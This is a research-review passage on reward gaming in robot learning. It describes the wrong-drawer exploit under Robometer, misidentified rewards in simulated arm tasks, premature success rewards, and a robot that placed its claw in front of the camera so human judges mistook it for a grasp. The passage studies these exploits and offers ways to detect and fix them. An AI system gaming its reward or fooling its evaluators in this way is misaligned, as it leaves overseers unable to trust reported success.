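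Liu and colleagues also describe a penalty that compares the generator with real data instead of with an earlier version of itself. The penalty is high when the generator rarely produces images that are common in the data. If 5% of a generator's output became an exploit and its distribution was otherwise unchanged, the penalty would rise by only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. At 99%, it would rise by 4.6. Such a penalty can stop an exploit from making up nearly all of the output, but it does little to remove one that appears only occasionally.

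## Reward gaming by robots

Unlike an image generator, a robot can change its camera images only by moving itself or something in the room, so most of the ways it can exploit a reward model are physical actions. A reward model that recognises objects and actions may still score some of these exploits too highly.

### A small average error can do a lot of damage

Researchers usually test a reward model by its average error on a set of recordings. But a policy in training moves towards whatever the model scores highest, instead of drawing from those recordings at random. The damage is usually measured as *regret*, which is the best policy's true reward minus the trained policy's true reward. Luo and colleagues credit Fluri and colleagues (2025) with the general result, stated in that paper's subtitle, that "low training error does not guarantee low regret".

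A reward model with a low average error can still produce a policy with high regret. In an invented example, a robot happens to wave its gripper in front of the camera in one of every 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores those attempts 1 when it should score them 0. Every other score is correct, so the average error is 0.001. A policy that only waves earns the maximum predicted reward but never does the task. If another policy could succeed every time, the regret is 1, the worst possible value.

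Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already found this pattern on three simulated arm tasks. They call it *reward misidentification*, meaning that the learned reward has a low test error but a policy trained on it does badly under the true reward. They used the true reward to decide which of two attempts was better, trained a network on 52,326 such pairs, and trained policies on the network's output.

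| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave these poor policies higher scores than the good ones (45.0 against 3.4 for reaching), so the reward was at fault, not the policy training. The reaching arm folded up and spun because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, most training attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the network had learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance is negative behind the patient's head, so the robot moved the spoon there.

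These networks received lists of numbers, such as positions and joint speeds, and no images. Removing the irrelevant numbers greatly improved reaching, much as restricting a discriminator's features would. It didn't help with feeding, where the network mainly went wrong in how it used a relevant feature. For scratching, extra data, more network capacity and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a working policy. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input showing whether the robot had just scratched the itch. That supports the Playroom group's aim of tying reward to human-interpretable events, although here the simulator supplied the event directly.

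### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment tests reward models that recognise objects and actions. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. A trial counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the task failed and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

Each experiment started with a policy trained on demonstrations, trained it further on a particular reward for 5,040 attempts, and tested the result on 512 new attempts. The simulator determined what had happened in each attempt, while the reward model received only the instruction and eight camera frames. In the main experiment, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

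| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate alone would suggest that training on Robometer had worked. Training on true completion, a reward based on how far the middle drawer ends up open, raised wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error, so the task can be learned without this side effect. The rise under Robometer was 9.2 points larger (±3.8). Since the task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

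Robometer's published recipe rewards predicted progress at each step and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer recordings, this threshold would have ended 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

The group then ran the policies on a real robot with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The success rates after the two kinds of training, 17.5% and 20.0%, were too close to tell apart.

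*RoboReward* reports more encouraging results with the same kind of reward. In simulation, the accuracy of its reward models on held-out recordings correlated strongly with the performance of the resulting policies (r = 0.83). On a real robot, training on RoboReward-8B raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, success reached 75% and 90%. Liang and colleagues likewise report that using Robometer for various kinds of robot learning gave success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

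These results are compatible with the wrong-drawer finding, because success rose there too, and a success rate doesn't show what the robot does when it fails. The drawer instruction in *RoboReward* was also only to pull the drawer out, so there was probably little chance of confusing one drawer with another.

### Why training increased both outcomes

Policy training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In idealised form, it chooses the probability p(x) of each possible attempt x so as to maximise

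Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / p₀(x))

where p₀ is the starting policy, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the derivative with respect to p(x) must equal the same constant for every x. This gives r(x) − β ln(p(x) / p₀(x)) = constant, and so

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Every attempt is reweighted according to its score. To see what happens to a whole class of outcomes c, such as wrong-drawer failures, start with a very large β and reduce it slightly. The share of that class then changes at the rate

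d ln p(c) / d(1/β) = (mean reward in c) − (mean reward over all attempts)

So a type of failure becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt. It doesn't have to outscore success.

On the drawer task, successes had a mean Robometer score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The mean over all attempts was 0.32, which means that the other failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly the mean for its type, the formula would give these shares:

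| Outcome | Mean score | Starting policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 23.2% | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 18.4% | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 58.4% | 47.3% |

The trained policies ended up at 27.4% and 25.0%. Luo and colleagues' finer calculation, which uses each attempt's own score and the reward gain that training achieved, predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. Across all eight of their Robometer runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Some mismatch is expected because the formula can only reweight what the starting policy already does, whereas training can also produce new behaviour.

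Individual attempts changed as the formula suggests. The group trained from a second starting policy and compared 2,560 pairs of attempts from before and after training. An ordinary failure became a success in 302 pairs and a wrong-drawer failure in 189. A success became a wrong-drawer failure in only 45.

With stronger optimisation, the result depends on which outcome gets the highest scores. The group also tried restricting the policy to a choice of 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the robot's movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. This is the familiar form of reward gaming, and the falling success rate would have exposed it.

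A KL penalty, which penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, protects more against rare exploits than common ones. Switching entirely to a behaviour with starting probability p₀ incurs a penalty of at least β · ln(1/p₀). This minimum is 6.9β for the gripper wave, which occurred once in 1,000 attempts, but only 2.0β for opening the wrong drawer, which the robot already did in 14.1% of attempts. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures grew as the policy moved further from its start, at every stage they measured, so gentler training would only have slowed the growth. Tien and colleagues tried a KL penalty, and their policies got worse. They thought this was because the discriminator used to estimate the penalty gave the policy something else to exploit.

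### How an overall accuracy of 85% hides the problem

Robometer would also have passed the usual accuracy check. This check often uses the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The 85% and 54% mentioned earlier are AUROCs of .850 against all failures and .539 against wrong-drawer failures.

The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC(all failures) = λ · AUROC(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(other failures)

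Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, which is 14.1 / (100 − 17.2), or about .17. Solving for the last term gives

(.850 − .17 × .539) / .83 ≈ .91

and the group measured .914. Other failures make up 83% of the total and are easy to recognise, because in most of them the robot gets hardly anywhere. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about .76.

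Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. The AUROC was .813 over all the attempts collected in that study, but .372 against wrong-drawer failures, which is worse than guessing. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts under different instructions to find out what Robometer's scores depended on. With "pick up the cup", average scores for every outcome dropped below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", the average for attempts that had opened the top drawer fell from 0.62 to 0.60, although these attempts should have scored highest. The average for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of action in the instruction but hardly at all on which drawer it names.

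This is the harder form of the Playroom's changed-instruction test because the new instruction describes something the robot can do in the scene. RoboReward-8B also failed it. When instructed to look for an opened top drawer, it scored attempts on the middle drawer 4.91 out of 5 and attempts on the top drawer 4.83, even though its rubric assigns a 1 for handling the wrong object.

Liang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by pairing some of Robometer's training videos with instructions from different tasks and setting the target progress to zero throughout. But like the randomly borrowed instructions in the Playroom, these examples rarely require the network to tell two drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend adding negative examples that show the same action on another object in the scene.

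The form of this extra supervision matters. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language models that answer questions about images, reports that semantic grounding reduced gaming, but that rewarding the model for mentioning certain keywords as evidence could introduce new shortcuts.

### Predicting an exploit before training

The reweighting formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that can be run in advance. They run the starting policy once, label each attempt, and score it with the reward model. They then compare the scores of the wrong-object attempts with those of the attempts they could replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so they compare its score with the average for all the others.

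Their second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy picked a cube mainly by its position, so the comparison is between stacking the red cube and stacking the decoy in its place. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. The group fixed a prediction for each arrangement before training.

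| Red cube's position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. The first two rows use the same cubes and the same reward model, and differ only in how the cubes are arranged. When the reward was true success, wrong stacks disappeared from the first arrangement too, so the arrangement itself did not make them unavoidable.

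In the third row, the policy chooses one position for both decoys. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube so low that the red cube's position scored higher on average across the two colours.

The check depends on choosing the right comparison, which requires understanding how the policy trades one outcome for another. In the second arrangement, wrong stacks scored about 0.52 on average, compared with 0.34 for all attempts, so the rule from the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase. Committing to the predictions beforehand at least prevents anyone from choosing the comparison to fit the result.

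The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the group made the prediction before training. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. On a real robot, that is few enough for a person to label the videos by hand. However, somebody has to think of the wrong event to label it, and the starting policy has to produce it at least occasionally, so the check would miss an exploit that only appears during training.

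### Putting the other objects back

The same reasoning suggests a repair. Opening the wrong drawer pays because the reward model gives credit for moving an object that the instruction doesn't name. Luo and colleagues remove that credit after each attempt:

1. Restore the simulator to its saved state at each of the eight frames.
2. Move every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it was at the start. Leave the robot and the named object as they are.
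3. Render the frames again and score them with the same reward model and instruction.

In the new images, the upper drawer has never moved. The mean score of wrong-drawer failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean score of successes falls only from 0.64 to 0.61. The check then predicts no increase in wrong-drawer failures.

Training on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, and training on true completion had about the same effect. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies from ordinary Robometer training, and both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

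Two controls help to explain why the method works. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back still left between 47 and 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts, so re-rendering alone does not help. A simpler rule, which withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, made performance worse. The starting policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes on the drawer task, and training on this rule cut successes to 25.

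Unlike ordinary augmentation, re-rendering leaves the model unchanged and alters one chosen part of the scene during scoring. Crops and colour changes could not replace it, because a cropped or darkened picture of an open upper drawer still shows the drawer open. Żołna and colleagues' spare blocks posed the same problem.

The method is precise, but it needs a simulator that can save and restore the scene, a list of the objects in it, and a way to decide which of them the instruction refers to. That last step is easy for "open the middle drawer" but hard for a Playroom request such as "the object next to the magenta table". Real video has no saved state to restore, so training has to happen in simulation.

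Re-rendering also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a lamp on its way to the drawer, re-rendering stands the lamp up again before the reward model scores the attempt. If a task requires moving something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a cup that blocks the drawer, re-rendering would undo that part of the work.

The group also tried a remedy that needs labels but no re-rendering. They trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had marked as successes or failures, and used it as the reward. From the second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures fell by 1.2, a change within the margin of error. Some of the attempts came from policies that had already trained on a learned reward, so the classifier's training data included examples of the exploits. A co-trained discriminator gets such examples automatically, but Luo and colleagues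 didn't test one.

### Rewards for unfinished tasks

A reward model can also respond to the right object but give the reward too early. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on an assembly task using only a general vision-language model's predictions of whether it had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. In pick-and-place tasks, the model often labelled the task a success as soon as the robot had picked up the object.

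Their correction, Demo2Reward, keeps the model and rewrites its instruction. They take a few demonstrations, cut each one off at every time step, and label the clips by whether the task was complete at that point. A second model then proposes new wordings, and each wording p gets the score

O(p) = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 · (share of finished clips accepted)

In a can-moving task, the model given the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.749. With the best rewrite, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that made it reject everything would score almost as high, at 1.000. Some searches get stuck on such instructions, so the group repeats the search from different starting points. The group tolerates missing some true successes because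 a false success can train the robot to do the wrong thing.

Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better on nearly every simulated task and sometimes matched policies trained on the true reward. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the new instruction again did about as well as the true reward. After around 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original wording.

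The false-positive rate of zero calls for caution because it comes from the same three demonstrations that guided the search. The group warn that the wording could prove overfit to those recordings if the visual conditions later change, and one of the successful rewrites calls a blue stick red. Every unfinished clip is the first part of a successful demonstration, so none shows the robot handling the wrong object. The search therefore does not specifically favour instructions that exclude wrong-drawer failures.

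A stricter threshold is another way to reduce false positives. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy partly on imagined attempts from a video model, keeping only those to which a reward model gives a probability of success above a set threshold. They report that this substantially reduces false positives. They derive their training method as an approximation to the reweighting formula above.

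Thresholds help when the model is less confident about its mistakes than about real successes. On the drawer task, Robometer was, if anything, more confident about its mistakes. The 0.6 threshold caught 89% of wrong-drawer failures in a set of 4,464 recordings, of which 45% were successes and 25% were wrong-drawer failures. Keeping only the attempts above the threshold would raise these shares to 59% and 40%. A policy trained to copy the remaining attempts would learn the wrong-drawer behaviour along with the correct one.

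### Wrong pixels and wrong events

Exploits like these differ from the lurid colours that some image generators produce. Changing the image while keeping the event the same can help tell them apart. If the inflated score disappears, the policy was exploiting a detail of the image.

The wrong-drawer exploit persisted when Luo and colleagues re-rendered the frames, and it also appeared with a real cabinet filmed by a real camera. In the real-world videos of the starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures at 0.59 on average and successes at 0.34, though there were only about a dozen trials of each. An exploit that relied on particular pixels would be unlikely to work both in re-rendered frames and on a real camera.

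The stacking task is less clear-cut. Stacking the decoy is a recognisable wrong event, but it could earn a higher reward because Robometer tended to score stacks from the second position higher, although position is irrelevant to the instruction. From the same position, the red cube scored slightly higher than the nearly red decoy, with 0.55 against 0.52 in the first position and 0.73 against 0.67 in the second. Without the effect of position, the check would have predicted no increase in wrong stacks. Making a reward model less sensitive to spurious features can therefore prevent some exploits that involve whole events, provided the model can already tell the right event from the wrong one, which Robometer could barely do on the drawer task.

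Some exploits arise outside the reward model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a robot on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The judges knew what a grasp was, but the image didn't contain enough information to rule one out. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.
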